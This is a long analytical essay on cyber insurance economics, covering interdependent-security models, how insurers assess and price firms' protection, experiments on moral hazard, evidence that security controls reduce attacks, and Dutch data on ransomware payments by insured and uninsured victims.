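Pre-screening means assessing a buyer's security, through an audit or questionnaire, before setting the price. In *Designing Cyber Insurance Policies*, Khalili, Naghizadeh and Liu modelled a single profit-maximizing insurer and buyers who may refuse its offer.

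The insurer sees a score equal to the buyer's true effort plus random error. It charges a base premium minus a discount for each point of the score, and it pays a fixed share of any loss. For a single buyer, insurance never raises effort above the uninsured level, however accurate the score. (The model assumes that effort always makes losses more predictable, which excludes the case, described by Ehrlich and Becker, where breaches are so likely that fair cover strengthens the motive to protect.)

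With two identical buyers whose efforts also protect each other, the result can change. Let x be the share of one buyer's effort that counts towards the other's protection, c the cost of a unit of effort, and μ′ the change in a buyer's expected loss from one more unit at the uninsured level. If the scores are exact, insurance raises total effort above the uninsured level when

(1 + x)·|μ′| > c.

Suppose a unit of effort costs 10. An uninsured buyer stops adding effort when one more unit would lower its expected loss by 9 and be worth another 1 to it by reducing the remaining risk, which it dislikes. Insurance removes that second motive. But if x = 0.5, the same unit also saves the neighbour 4.5, so an insurer covering both sees its expected claims fall by 13.5 at a cost of 10. It therefore pays for more effort than the buyers would choose on their own. If x = 0.1, claims fall by only 9.9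 and the condition fails. Insurance improves security here only if the neighbour's benefit is worth more than the motive that insurance removes.

Error in the score weakens the effect because it makes the premium uncertain. A careful firm can get a bad audit by chance and pay more. Risk-averse buyers want compensation for that risk, so the insurer ties less of the price to the score. Khalili and colleagues prove that some error is tolerable under further conditions. If the score carries no information, total effort falls below its level without insurance.

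The buyers accept the contract because, if one refuses, the insurer writes a new contract for the other alone and has no reason to reward effort that protects the one who refused. This resembles the two-firm case in which the neighbour responds to a departure. The proofs cover two identical buyers, so they do not settle what happens in a large network, where one departure would change the others' contracts very little.

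### The price of these powers

With compulsory cover, security depends on the gap between the premiums, so the insurer can raise both equally and collect more money without weakening security. In the two-firm example, premiums of 100 and 152 would secure the network just as well as 10 and 62, but each firm would then pay 148 in all. Hofmann accepts that a compulsory monopolist without a profit cap would raise its premiums without limit.

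Under the profit cap, the insurer has no financial reason to choose the efficient premiums. Hofmann proves that it can reach the best level of protection while earning the permitted profit, but it could earn the same profit at other levels. Fair premiums, for example, also yield zero profit. Something else, such as a public mandate, therefore has to make the insurer choose efficiently. Hofmann sees no empirical evidence that monopoly insurers behave inefficiently. The Swiss cantonal insurers support her to a degree, since they operate under public control and earn little or no profit.

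A cap set as a percentage of premiums would be worse than a fixed sum, because the insurer could then earn more by letting risk and premiums grow. *The Dark Side of Insurance* argues more broadly that insurers may act to maintain long-term risks, because their business depends on those risks. In the insurance trap that Massacci and colleagues describe, customers stay insured because the network has become more dangerous, and the insurer profits without doing anything.

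The gains to set against these costs may be modest. In the population of unequal agents above, the compulsory monopoly lowers the average total cost from 41.8 under fair premiums to 40.5, so extra running costs of 1.3 per agent would cancel the gain. Hofmann concedes that a monopolist may be wasteful and slow to innovate, but considers this less serious in insurance than in other markets. That seems reasonable for fire insurance, but cyber insurers have to keep up with attackers who change their methods, so slow innovation could do much more harm there.

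Compulsion also leaves some agents worse off. In the same illustration, just over half the population, everyone whose protection costs more than 46, pays more than under fair premiums. Hofmann notes that efficiency and fairness can conflict in this way. She also gives an argument for compulsion unrelated to infection. Governments rarely leave disaster victims without help, so people who expect a rescue insure and protect themselves too little.

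Regulators could avoid a monopoly by setting the rebates and surcharges themselves, through taxes on insurance contracts. Hofmann prefers to regulate only the monopolist's profit, arguing that an insurer knows more than a regulator about its customers' costs and risks. That is plausible for an established insurer with years of claims data, but less obvious for a new compulsory scheme, which would start with no better information than the regulator.

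### Standards, liability and subsidies

A regulator can impose a minimum standard without a monopoly insurer. At c = 48, requiring both firms to protect themselves costs each of them 48, the same as the single insurer's scheme with its refund, and neither can escape the rule by changing insurers. The rule does worse when costs vary widely. Requiring everyone in the population above to protect themselves would end breaches, but it would cost 50 per agent on average, compared with 41.8 under fair premiums alone. The regulator could exempt those with high costs, but then every firm would have a reason to exaggerate its costs.

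Liability makes a firm pay for the infections it passes on, which is enough to keep both firms protected at c = 48 in the two-firm example. Hofmann compares strict liability, where the firm always pays for harm it causes, with negligence, where it pays only if it took less care than the courts require. Both rules give the right incentive in her model. She favours negligence when firms are risk-averse and there are many victims, because strict liability can leave one firm with all the losses.

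Both rules depend on finding out who caused the infection. Khalili and colleagues assume a 13 percent chance of this, and liability then raises the provider's best discount only from $15,900 to $16,400. In the two-firm example, the same chance cuts an unprotected firm's expected liability to a protected neighbour from 20 to 2.6, which is too little to justify protection that costs 48. The 13 percent figure is the share of cyber incidents in a claims study that could be attributed to a third party. It does not measure how often a victim of such an incident can prove its case, so the true chance could be much higher or lower.

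Subsidies and taxes work without tracing anyone. With fair insurance and c = 48, a subsidy of just over 16 is enough to make each firm protect itself even if its neighbour does not, and just over 8 is enough if each trusts the other to do so. A tax on being unprotected has the same effect and raises no revenue when it succeeds. A tax on unprotected firms' insurance policies fails at this cost if cover is voluntary, because a firm with a protected neighbour can drop both its policy and its protection and bear a cost of 46 instead of paying 48 for protection.

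La worked out what such charges should look like in large networks. Once each agent's costs include the harm it does to others, any arrangement that minimises total cost is also an equilibrium, and under a mild technical condition there is only one equilibrium. That would remove the danger of settling in the equilibrium where no agent protects itself. La stresses that the model is simplified and that readers should not expect its numbers to hold in practice.

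Insurers could also sell less cover. *Self-Protection and Insurance with Interdependencies* (Kunreuther and Muermann, 2007) shows that deductibles can correct part of the underinvestment and leave the insured better off. At c = 43, two firms with full fair cover stop protecting themselves. If their policies paid no more than about 29 percent of a loss, both would bear enough risk to keep protecting themselves, and each would pay 43 instead of 52. All insurers would have to apply the limit, since a firm that could get full cover for 40 would take it. At c = 48 no limit on cover helps, because even an uninsured firm stops protecting itself when c reaches 46.

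The remaining option is to weaken the connection. Schwartz's 2016 work gives the example of electronic road signs. One manufacturer's signs all had the same default password and allowed remote access, so attackers could reach them from anywhere. Pranksters also altered signs in Texas that had no remote access, but they had to go to each one, switch it on and get past the password by hand. Without remote access, q is zero and a breach of one sign cannot spread to another. Protection is then worth 40 both to its owner and to the network. An insurer needs no special powers, because fair premiums give the right incentive.

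## Can insurers see and price protection?

To give protected firms rebates, add surcharges for unprotected ones or even charge fair premiums, an insurer must be able to tell the two kinds of firm apart. In the two-firm example, the insurer could see whether a firm had paid for protection. A real insurer has to judge hundreds of machines, accounts and habits that change from week to week, and its premiums have to cover the cost of that work.

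### What an insurer can find out

Most insurers start with a form. The questions usually concern network protection, multi-factor login, backups, staff awareness and privacy, according to the Stimson Center's *Market Incentives*. In *Mapping the coverage of security controls in cyber insurance proposal forms*, Woods, Agrafiotis and colleagues checked which security measures were covered by 24 forms from British and American insurers. A form costs little and can cover things that nobody can see from outside, such as whether a firm keeps backups. But the applicant fills it in, and may overstate its security or not know the answers. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, points out that a firm's systems are complex and keep changing, so even an honest answer can soon be out of date (FDD 2026).

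Other methods rely less on the applicant's word.

| Method | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | The applicant's own account of its controls, including backups and training | Whether the answers are right, and whether they stay right |
| Outside scan | Open ports, outdated software and remote-access systems that face the internet | Backups, staff habits and most of the internal network |
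| Internal scan | Unpatched or unauthorised software inside the network | Any part of the network that the customer keeps closed |
| Penetration test | Whether hired attackers can get in, and how | Weaknesses they did not look for, or that appear later |
| Monitoring during the policy | New flaws and stolen passwords as they come to light | Weak points inside the network, unless the customer grants access |
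| Check after a claim | Which controls the firm really had on the day of the breach | Every customer that has not had a breach |

Scans from the internet can find some of the systems that intruders most often use to get in. *Strengthening Cyber Resilience Through Insurance* (Pain and Romanosky, 2026) cites figures from Coalition, a cyber insurer, showing that intruders got in through virtual private networks in 45 percent of ransomware claims in 2024 and through remote desktop software in another 18 percent. A scan can find both kinds of system but cannot detect whether a criminal already has a working password, so some insurers also pay specialists to look for stolen accounts on criminal forums.

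An advantage of monitoring is that it continues after the sale. In March 2024, for example, insurers warned their customers about a flaw in Citrix software and told them how to patch it. But many customers resist closer inspection. Pain and Romanosky report that some worry the information they share will affect their future prices and cover. The worry is reasonable, because an insurer that priced by protection would use the information that way.

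### What price filings and sales records show

American insurers have to file many of their policies and pricing formulas with state regulators, which lets researchers read them. *Content analysis of cyber insurance policies* (Romanosky, Ablon, Kuehn and Jones, 2019), the best-known study of these filings, found that many insurers charged a flat rate based on expected loss. Others adjusted the rate for the customer's revenue or assets, the amount of cover and the industry. Only the more sophisticated formulas used customers' answers about their security controls. Under a flat rate, a firm gets no discount for installing multi-factor login.

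Woods, Moore and Simpson, in *The County Fair Cyber Loss Distribution*, used prices from the filings of 26 insurers to infer the losses that the insurers must have expected. This is a sensible way to estimate average losses when claims data are scarce, but it cannot show whether a careful firm and a careless one in the same industry pay different prices for good reason. A paper quoted in Schneier's *On Cybersecurity Insurance* found that discounts offered "only a marginal incentive to invest in security".

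Pain and Romanosky summarise a newer study by Dingchen Ning of American firms that dealt with one of the largest insurance brokers between 2019 and 2022. Ning had both outside vendors' security scores and the firms' own answers to a security survey. The firms' answers predicted which applicants obtained cover, but the vendors' scores did not. The scores also made no meaningful difference to the premiums small firms paid. Insurers limited their exposure mainly by capping cover, particularly for large firms.

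So insurers seem to have relied on the weaker information. They have some excuse, because often only large insurers have access to the scores. Vendors also sometimes revise the scores after an incident, which makes them look more useful in hindsight than they were when the policy was sold. The data also come from one broker and end in 2022.

Prices are also crude because insurers learn slowly which protections work. Insurers in the late 1800s took years to discover that sprinklers reduced fire claims and to offer discounts for them. A cyber insurer that waits as long for its claims data may learn which control worked against earlier attackers rather than current ones.

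I have found no sign in more recent market figures that prices have become much sharper.

Rates fell by an average of 5 percent in the last quarter of 2024, according to the *2025 Cybersecurity Insurance Report* (2025) by the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, the body of American state regulators. Underwriters looked favourably on firms that invested in controls, and many of these firms sought higher limits and lower deductibles. Fitch Ratings' *Cyber-Insurance Growth Brings Rising Underwriting Risks* (2026) reports that total American premiums grew by nearly 11 percent in 2025, while the number of policies grew by about 34 percent. The average premium per policy therefore fell by about 17 percent, perhaps partly because the new buyers were smaller. A general fall of that size can easily hide any discount a single firm earned by patching its servers.

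### Refusing cover instead of raising the price

Insurers use what they learn about protection more readily to decide whom to insure than to set prices. Pain and Romanosky report that Allianz turned down a financial firm with inadequate endpoint and network protection, and an airport that lacked multi-factor login for remote access, among other protections.

Insurers can improve security more by refusing to cover unprotected firms than by charging fair premiums. If insurers in the two-firm example charge fair premiums but sell only to protected firms, a firm protects itself when the cost of protection is below the limits in the last row.

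| Arrangement | Limit if the other firm protects | Limit if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| No insurance | 46 | 34.24 |
| Fair premiums for every firm | 40 | 32 |
| Fair premiums, protected firms only | 46 | 38.24 |

An unprotected firm now bears its own risk, as it would without an insurance market. A protected firm can insure against infection from its neighbour for 20 instead of bearing a burden of 24. Access to cover therefore becomes a small reward for protection, and to offer it, the insurer only needs to know whether the firm is protected.

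Like a requirement written into the policy, refusing cover works only while rival insurers do the same. It also has less effect on a firm that doesn't much want insurance. Some firms buy cover mainly because a customer's contract requires it, and if they are refused, they could lose that contract as well.

### Leaving the customer part of the loss

Partial cover preserves some of the incentive to protect even when the insurer cannot observe protection, and its several forms work differently.

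Suppose a firm has a 10 percent chance of a breach each year. Half of all breaches cost it $20,000 and the other half $200,000. Multi-factor login costs $900 a year and halves the chance of a breach. Better backups cost $800 a year and cut the large loss to $100,000. The table shows how much each measure saves the firm on average when bought alone, ignoring the firm's dislike of risk.

| Policy | Saving from multi-factor login | Saving from backups |
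|---|---|---|
| No insurance | $5,500 | $5,000 |
| Full cover, same premium for everyone | $0 | $0 |
| Firm pays the first $20,000 | $1,000 | $0 |
| Firm pays 20 percent of any loss | $1,100 | $1,000 |

The firm buys multi-factor login whether it has to pay the first $20,000 of a loss or a percentage of the whole loss. Only the percentage share gives it a reason to buy the backups, because the $20,000 stays the same however large the breach becomes. With a $10 million cap on the payout, a firm that could lose $50 million still bears most of a very large loss, which may explain why insurers can accept crude prices for large customers.

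Some insurers lower the deductible for customers who take up recommended security services. If the firm above gets a $10,000 deductible for installing multi-factor login, that measure saves it $1,500 instead of $1,000. But the lower deductible also halves the firm's financial incentive to take measures that the insurer doesn't check. Staff training that cut the chance of a breach by a further percentage point would save the firm $100 a year instead of $200.

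### Hidden protection with an attacker

Zhang and Zhu (2017), in *Attack-Aware Cyber Insurance of Interdependent Computer Networks*, ask what happens when an attacker also reacts to the policy. The insurer sees the user's losses but not its protection. The user chooses a protection level u and the attacker an attack level a, both between 0 and 1, and the average loss is ln(a/u + 1). The insurer pays a share s of the loss. The user tries to minimise, and the attacker to maximise,

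γ(1 − s)·ln(a/u + 1) + c_u·u − c_a·a,

where c_u and c_a are the costs of protection and attack, and γ measures how much the user cares about losses. In equilibrium,

u = γ(1 − s)/(c_u + c_a) and a = (c_u/c_a)·u.

More cover reduces the user's protection, as usual, but it also reduces the attack in the same proportion, so a/u stays at c_u/c_a and the average loss does not change. With both costs and γ equal to 1, protection and attack are both 0.5 without insurance and 0.25 with half cover, and the average loss is 0.69 in both cases. Since cover seems to do no harm, Zhang and Zhu conclude that the insurer should offer full cover at a premium equal to the average loss. With full cover, the user stops protecting and the attacker stops attacking.

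That last step is shaky because the formula is undefined when a and u are both zero. The attacker's motive is a more serious problem. In this model the attacker gains only from the part of the loss that the insurer does not repay, which might fit a saboteur who wants to hurt one particular victim. But a thief who sells stolen data earns the same whether or not the victim has insurance. If the attacker's gain equals the whole loss, half cover in the same example lowers protection to 0.33, raises the attack to 0.67, and increases the average loss from 0.69 to 1.10. The model's reassuring result therefore probably doesn't hold for ordinary cybercrime.

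Zhang and Zhu also find a minimum level of cover. The user in their model is so averse to large losses that no policy is workable if it leaves the user too big a share. When γ is 2 and the two costs are equal, the insurer must pay more than 28 percent of the loss. An insurer that can't see protection normally has a reason to keep cover low, so it may have to choose from a fairly narrow range of cover levels.

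### When customers know more about their own risk

Firms may also know things about their risk that the insurer doesn't. Hu and colleagues compare three settings, in which a customer never learns whether it is low-risk or high-risk, learns this after signing the contract, or knows it before signing. In all three, there is a single insurer, which cannot observe protection. They base the two types on real incident data and assume that 80 percent of customers are low-risk.

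Risk-neutral customers buy no insurance because the insurer adds a 20 percent mark-up. The results below are for risk-averse customers, with effort measured from 0 to 1.

| When the customer learns its type | Premium | Share of the loss covered | Effort, low-risk | Effort, high-risk | Insurer's expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 28.6 | 96.6% | 0.166 | 0.166 | 20.8 |
| After signing | 27.9 | 96.8% | 0.145 | 0.193 | 20.1 |
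| Before signing | 25.4 | 96.7% or 96.8% | 0.148 | 0.196 | 17.6 |

The customer's private knowledge costs the insurer about 15 percent of its profit. In the last setting, the insurer offers two contracts, one designed for each type of customer. The contracts are nearly the same, with premiums that differ by about 0.01, even though expected claims are about 14.8 for a high-risk customer and about 5.9 for a low-risk one. Even this menu barely prices risk, which is similar to what Ning found in the broker's records.

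Two features of the model limit the conclusions it supports about security. The premium discount depends on a score that the insurer fixes before the contract starts, so a customer cannot earn a larger discount by working harder afterwards. A discount still raises effort, but only because the model assumes that customers become more averse to risk as they become richer, the opposite of what economists usually assume. If risk aversion did not change with wealth, the discount would not affect effort.

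Hu and colleagues let neighbours' efforts protect the customer, but the published profits follow from their formulas only if the neighbours contribute nothing, so the profits apply to a firm on its own. They also can't be used to measure how far insurance reduces effort, because the paper gives uninsured effort only for risk-neutral customers.

### When an answer on the form is wrong

An insurer can also check the form after a breach, when investigators are examining the systems anyway. The best-known case is *Travelers v. International Control Services* (2022). The customer, an electronics manufacturer in Illinois, had stated that it used multi-factor login for administrators' access. After a ransomware attack, Travelers found that the company used it for the firewall but not for its servers. Travelers sued to cancel the policy retroactively, and the company agreed within weeks. This kind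 of cancellation, called rescission, leaves the customer with no cover at all, whereas rejecting a claim leaves the rest of the policy in force.

Checks of this kind could in principle replace inspection. Suppose a firm can spend 10 to cut its chance of losing 100 from 40 to 20 percent. It tells the insurer that it has done so and pays 20 for full cover. If it lies, it saves 10 but may lose its policy after a breach. It would then get its premium back but bear the loss itself, leaving it 80 worse off. Lying is unprofitable if the insurer catches more than about 31 percent of the false answers among breached firms, and the insurer needs to check only those firms.

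Few insurers seem willing to use claims to enforce the controls that customers say they have. According to FDD, they have not done so for fear of losing business or losing in court. Pain and Romanosky cite an analysis by the broker Willis Towers Watson of 4,650 claims, in which 92 percent of the reported losses fell within the cover. That is good for customers, and it also suggests that a wrong answer about controls seldom costs them a payout. Stricter enforcement would punish firms that misunderstood a question as well as those that lied. The Travelers case did not settle how exact an answer legally has to be, since the parties ended it by agreement.

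### Breaches that the insurer never hears about

Some customers prefer not to claim. A claim brings in lawyers, investigators and the insurer's staff, and each of them makes it more likely that news of the breach will get out. Investors and clients may then trust the firm less. If the deductible is d, the chance that a claim reveals the breach is p, and the damage from publicity is y, the firm gains by claiming only if its loss is above

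d + p·y.

Suppose a firm has a $50,000 deductible, and filing a claim carries a 10 percent chance of a leak that would do $2 million of damage to its reputation. The firm will not report any loss below $250,000, which is the deductible plus the expected reputational damage of $200,000. This applies only to breaches that the firm can hide and that would reflect badly on it. It has no reason to hide an attack that the public already knows about, or a worm that has hit everyone.

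The policy is therefore worth less to the firm than the contract suggests, and an insurer will overcharge if it sets the premium as if every loss above $50,000 led to a claim. Unclaimed losses preserve the firm's motive to protect itself, much as a higher deductible would, but they also leave gaps in the claims data that an insurer would use to learn which controls work. Laws that force firms to disclose breaches weaken the reason for silence, but a survey cited by Pain and Romanosky suggests they have not removed it. In that survey, 71 percent of cybersecurity leaders in America, Britain and Ireland said they might not report a data breach.

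### Which customers pay more for poor protection

Insurers do not seem to price protection in policies for private individuals. *Insurance vs Digital Harm*, a 2025 study by Jain, Hrle and Woods in the *Journal of Cybersecurity*, examined 24 personal cyber policies from the United States and Britain and found prices for 21 of them. The median price was $99 a year, and most policies had payout limits of $25,000 to $100,000. Prices varied mainly with the limit, and the study found no sign of discounts for antivirus software or multi-factor login. This is unsurprising because the sums are small. One insurer expected to pay about $9 a year per policy for computer attacks, so a control that halved this amount would justify a discount of $4.50, less than the cost of checking that the customer was using it.

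A small firm's protection affects whether it can get cover more than it affects the price. Small firms also get scans and warnings, which may be worth more to them than a discount. In one survey, though, nearly a third of respondents did not know that their policy included such free services. Pain and Romanosky doubt that better terms change many decisions. In their example, a firm won't spend $100,000 on security to save $10,000 on a policy that pays at most $100,000.

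Insurers come closest to pricing protection for large companies, whose premiums are high enough to justify a penetration test and a negotiation. Even for these companies, the reward for better protection is often more cover rather than a lower premium. Resilience, another cyber insurer, describes a global veterinary medicine company that could get only limited insurance because its security controls were immature, and then worked through a list of improvements with its insurer. Resilience chose this case to show its own success, so it is weak evidence of what usually happens.

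Some proposed contracts would also charge a firm for the danger it poses to others. Pain and Romanosky discuss several of these designs, including those of Khalili and colleagues, and write that such features "have yet to find a commercial application".

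## What insured organisations actually do

Insurers see only part of their customers' protection, and premiums depend only weakly on it. Under these conditions, the models predict that insurance makes firms more careless. Researchers have looked for this effect in laboratory games, surveys and police files on ransomware. They can decide who gets insurance in the laboratory but not among real firms, which have much more at stake than participants playing for small sums.

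### Why comparing insured and uninsured firms misleads

Insurers often refuse applicants with weak controls, so insured firms tend to have stronger controls than uninsured ones. Suppose half of all firms have strong controls and a 5 percent yearly chance of a breach, while the other half have weak controls and a 15 percent chance. If insurers accept 80 percent of the strong firms and 20 percent of the weak ones, the average breach rate is 7 percent among insured firms and 13 percent among uninsured firms, even though cover has no effect on risk in this example. If cover made every insured firm careless and raised its risk by 2 percentage points, insured firms would still have a lower breach rate, at 9 percent against 13.

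Selection can also work in the other direction. A firm that has just suffered a breach, or that holds data criminals want, has more reason to buy a policy, and this makes insured firms look worse than cover alone would make them. It is impossible to tell from the two averages alone which kind of selection is stronger.

Insurers' claims reports cannot show how cover affects behaviour, because they include no uninsured firms for comparison. For example, *The Ransomware Pricing Paradox* (Meurs, Cartwright and colleagues, 2025) cites a report by the insurer Coalition that puts the average ransomware claim in 2024 at $292,000. That figure is useful only for setting premiums. Insurers also have a commercial interest in what they publish. According to Underhill (2026), in *Coalition*, the company has warned that attacks using AI could raise claims and premiums, which may be right but also helps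 to sell policies.

### How people protect themselves when risks are linked

How people behave in an interdependent network can be studied without insurance. Kunreuther, Silvasi and colleagues (2009), in *Bayesian analysis of deterministic and stochastic prisoner's dilemma games*, had 520 people, mostly students, play in pairs. In each of ten rounds, each player decided whether to pay 12 units for protection. An unprotected player could suffer a loss, which always spread to the partner. At these prices, a single round was a prisoner's dilemma for players who cared only about average earnings.

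In one version of the game, the researchers made the losses certain instead of random. Each player lost 10 if exactly one of them was unprotected and 16 if both were.

| Chance of a direct loss | Size of the loss | Protected, when players saw their partner's choice | Protected, when they did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50 | 25% | 26% |
| 40% | 25 | 27% | 34% |
| 60% | 19 | 38% | 46% |
| Certain losses | 10 or 16 | 57% | Not tested |

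Players protected far more often when losses were certain than when they were uncertain, even though the average losses were about the same. Luck seems to explain part of the difference. A player who went unprotected and suffered no loss was less likely to return the partner's cooperation in the next round.

This comparison bears on insurance more directly than Kunreuther and colleagues suggest. In the game with a 40 percent chance of losing 25, each player's expected loss is 10 if one player is unprotected and 16 if both are. An insurer that saw both players' choices and charged fair premiums would therefore turn the random game into the certain one. If players responded to premiums as they did to certain losses, this insurance would raise protection from about 30 percent to 57 percent. Removing uncertainty made players more careful in the laboratory, whereas in most of the models it makes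 people less careful.

The experiment supports only tentative conclusions because nobody in it held a policy, players had the same partner for ten rounds, and only one pair per session received its winnings from the game. Each player's premium would also have to depend on the partner's behaviour, which Bolot and Lelarge consider impractical.

Other experiments study situations where each agent wants to protect only if the others do. Hess, Holt and Smith (2007), in *Coordination of strategic responses to security threats*, found that players who decided at the same time very often failed to reach the outcome where everyone protects. They did better when they could choose the order of their moves, and when each player's own protection could stop the largest single threat to that player. *Interdependent security experiments* likewise reports that participants rarely reached the efficient outcome.

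These failures may weaken the case against competing insurers. In the two-firm example, fair insurance can do harm by removing the outcome in which both firms protect themselves. Real players seldom reach that outcome without help, so insurance may discourage less protection than the models imply.

### Does cover make people careless?

*Risk reduction in compulsory disaster insurance* (Mol, Botzen and Blasch, 2020) tested for moral hazard with a flood game played by 357 people. Each player had a virtual house worth 240,000 units of play money and 75,000 in savings, and could pay for measures to reduce flood damage in each of 12 rounds. Sixty randomly chosen players had no insurance. The others had compulsory cover with a deductible, and some could also get a premium discount for reducing damage, a loan to spread the cost of the measures, or both.

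Insured players spent less on reducing damage than uninsured ones when the chance of a flood was 15 percent per round, but not when it was 3 percent, possibly because rare floods give even uninsured players little reason to invest. Over 12 rounds, a measure that prevents 50,000 in damage per flood saves an uninsured player 90,000 on average at the higher probability but only 18,000 at the lower one. The premium discount raised investment, as the models predict.

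Whether a firm resembles the 3 percent house or the 15 percent house depends on the threat. Meurs and colleagues cite estimates that ransomware hits about 1.3 percent of large Dutch companies a year and 0.6 percent of medium-sized ones. Moral hazard may therefore be weak for ransomware, but it could be stronger for more frequent trouble, such as fraudulent emails. Like backups, the flood measures limit damage. They help nobody but the homeowner, so the experiment does not test spending that protects neighbours.

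CYBECO, a research project funded by the European Union, ran from May 2017 to April 2019 and included experiments on cyber insurance (Cyberwatching.eu, *CYBECO*). In the first experiment, CYBECO (2019) asked participants to act as the head of IT at a small or medium-sized firm and let them buy a measure that made an attack less likely, an insurance policy, or both. In the second, CYBECO gave participants a sum to spend and a mock-up of a risk calculator that recommended a combination of protection and cover.

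*Cyberinsurance adoption strategies and security of online behaviour* (Gómez, Branley-Bell and colleagues, 2025) reports an online experiment of the same kind with 4,800 participants in four countries. The researchers varied the pricing and whether the attack was intentional, then observed how safely participants behaved online. Insured participants behaved at least as safely after buying cover as before. Many participants also bought more insurance and more protection than was best for them financially, but such excess makes a network safer.

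This is the most direct test of moral hazard in cyber insurance, and it has a large sample. But if participants chose their own cover, as they did in CYBECO's first experiment, cautious people may have been more likely to buy it, and the result would partly reflect who bought insurance, as in the comparison of real firms. Gómez and colleagues also found that linking premiums to protection led to more rational decisions. This does not show that such premiums improve security, because for people who overprotect, a more rational decision may mean buying less protection.

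*Moral hazard in natural disaster insurance markets* (Hudson, Botzen and colleagues, 2017) also found no moral hazard when it applied four statistical models to survey data from Germany and the United States. The same doubt applies, since people who worry about disasters may both insure and prepare. Householders are also an uncertain guide to companies, where the person who buys the policy may not be the one who decides whether to patch the servers.

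### Do security controls reduce breaches?

Even if insurers could persuade customers to adopt better controls, the network would benefit only if those controls worked, which is hard to show. Firms with more security measures often report more attacks. Gandal, Moore and colleagues, in *Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents*, cite a study of American hospitals that found this pattern. They also cite a hospital study by Kwon and Johnson that separated spending before a breach from spending after it. Hospitals that had invested beforehand were less likely to suffer a later breach.

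Gandal and colleagues studied Israeli firms with more than ten employees, using a mandatory official survey that covered 20 security measures and asked whether the firm had handled a cyber attack in the past 12 months. Their sample was the 993 firms that knew of a government security guide published in 2017, and 46 percent of these had handled an attack. In a simple comparison, each additional measure was associated with a 2.3 percentage point higher chance of an attack, because firms buy protection after being attacked and attractive targets protect themselves more.

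To get around this, they used an instrumental variable, something that affects protection but has no other link to attacks. Their instrument was whether a firm reported that it had fully implemented the guide, as 384 firms did, which they took as a sign that the firm was vigilant before the period in question. The estimate then changed sign, and each additional measure lowered the chance of an attack by 4.7 percentage points. Six basic measures together, including two-factor login, prompt updates and encryption, lowered it by 38 points, for example from 80 to 42 percent for a large firm with high revenue, online sales and cloud services.

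The size of that effect is much less certain than its direction. Its 95 percent confidence interval runs from a fall of about 81 points to a rise of about 5. The estimate also rests on a small difference in reported attacks. After adjusting for size and industry, firms that had implemented the guide were about 6 points less likely to report an attack and about 15 points more likely to have all six basic measures. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the estimated fall of 38 points. In this calculation, the whole difference in attacks is attributed to the six measures, but these firms may also have had more of the other 14 measures or trained their staff better.

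Gandal and colleagues argue that their estimate is more likely to be too low, since some firms probably followed the guide only after an attack. Both objections are reasonable, but they imply errors in opposite directions. The survey also counted failed attacks that a firm had to deal with, and only about a tenth of the attacked firms reported any harm. Still, the study is better evidence that controls work than any simple comparison, and it supports the idea that insurers could improve security by requiring them. It doesn't cover insurance, so it can't show whether insurers actually do this.

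### Whether insured victims pay more in ransom

In the cases so far, insurance could harm others only by weakening the insured firm's protection, but ransomware adds a second way. Criminals encrypt a victim's files and demand money for the key, and often threaten to publish stolen data as well. If insurance leads victims to pay more often or to pay more, the crime becomes more profitable. In models where attackers respond to rewards, this draws in more of them. Uninsured firms are then in more danger, even if every insured firm protects itself as well as before.

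The best data on this come from the Netherlands. *Ransomware Economics*, by Meurs, Cartwright and colleagues, combines attacks reported to the Dutch police between 2019 and 2022 with cases from an incident response company, which victims hire to deal with attacks. Removing duplicates left 481 successful attacks on organisations. The table covers the 382 for which the researchers knew both whether the victim was insured and whether it paid the ransom.

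| | Insured victims | Uninsured victims |
|---|---|---|
| Number of victims | 75 | 307 |
| Share that paid | 44% | 24% |
| Average payment by those that paid | €708,000 | €133,000 |
| Average income for criminals per victim | €312,000 | €32,000 |

Insured organisations made up a fifth of these victims and paid 70 percent of the ransom money. But insured victims may be larger, and larger victims pay more. Meurs and colleagues therefore used a hurdle model, which estimates whether a victim pays and then, among those that pay, how much. The model adjusts for the victim's revenue, its backups, the theft of data, the year and whether the case came from the police or the response company.

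After these adjustments, insured victims were no more likely to pay than uninsured ones, but when they did pay, their payments were about 2.8 times as large. The raw ratio was 5.3, so differences between the victims explain part of the gap. Data theft had a larger effect, multiplying payments by about 4.4.

The finding that cover does not affect the decision to pay is uncertain, because insured victims' odds of paying could be anywhere from a third of uninsured victims' odds to nearly double. Adjusting for the response company may also hide part of insurance's effect. About half of its clients paid, compared with 21 percent of victims known only to the police. Policies often provide such a company, so if cover leads victims to hire one and the company makes payment easier, the adjustment removes that effect from the estimate. But victims in deep trouble may be the ones that call for help,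 in which case the adjustment is right.

In their later paper, Meurs and colleagues divided a negotiation into stages, from the attacker's willingness to bargain to the payment and its aftermath. They again found no link between cover and the decision to negotiate or pay, but insured victims received smaller discounts on the initial demand. One explanation is that attackers who know about a policy expect the victim to be able to pay. The ransomware group Conti is known to have searched victims' files for insurance documents.

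The later paper analyses the same 481 incidents, so the two papers are not independent evidence. Only one researcher could read the confidential files and code the cases. The police records probably miss many victims, because only 34 of the 55 Dutch firms in the response company's files had reported their attack to the police.

Meurs and colleagues offer a good reason why insurance might raise the amount of a ransom payment but not the chance of one. Policies often cover income lost during an outage as well as the ransom. A victim with both kinds of cover can afford either to pay or to wait while it restores its systems, so the two effects may cancel out. Connolly and Borrion's interviews with 41 British victims fit this explanation. The eight that paid did so mainly to avoid bankruptcy, and cover for lost income could have spared some of them the need. But a theoretical and empirical study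 by Anna Cartwright and others found that insurance can make payment more likely in some circumstances, chiefly by giving the victim ready money.

### What working backups change

Backups have a clearer effect than insurance on the decision to pay.

| State of the victim's backups | Victims | Share that paid | Average payment by those that paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| No backups | 104 | 27% | €51,000 |
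| Backups that could not restore anything | 78 | 58% | €361,000 |
| Backups that restored part of the data | 87 | 28% | €488,000 |
| Backups that restored everything | 122 | 11% | €1,513,000 |

With the other factors held constant, fully working backups cut the odds of paying a ransom by about 96 percent compared with having none. Victims whose backups failed paid most often. Meurs and colleagues suggest that firms with valuable data are more likely to make backups, so those whose backups fail have more to lose than those that never made any. This is another selection effect, so the raw comparison understates how much working backups reduce the odds of paying.

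The 13 victims that gave in despite having full backups paid €19.7 million, more than any other group. Some may have wanted to stop the publication of stolen data, which backups cannot prevent. In this sample, backups reduced the number of payments far more clearly than the total amount paid.

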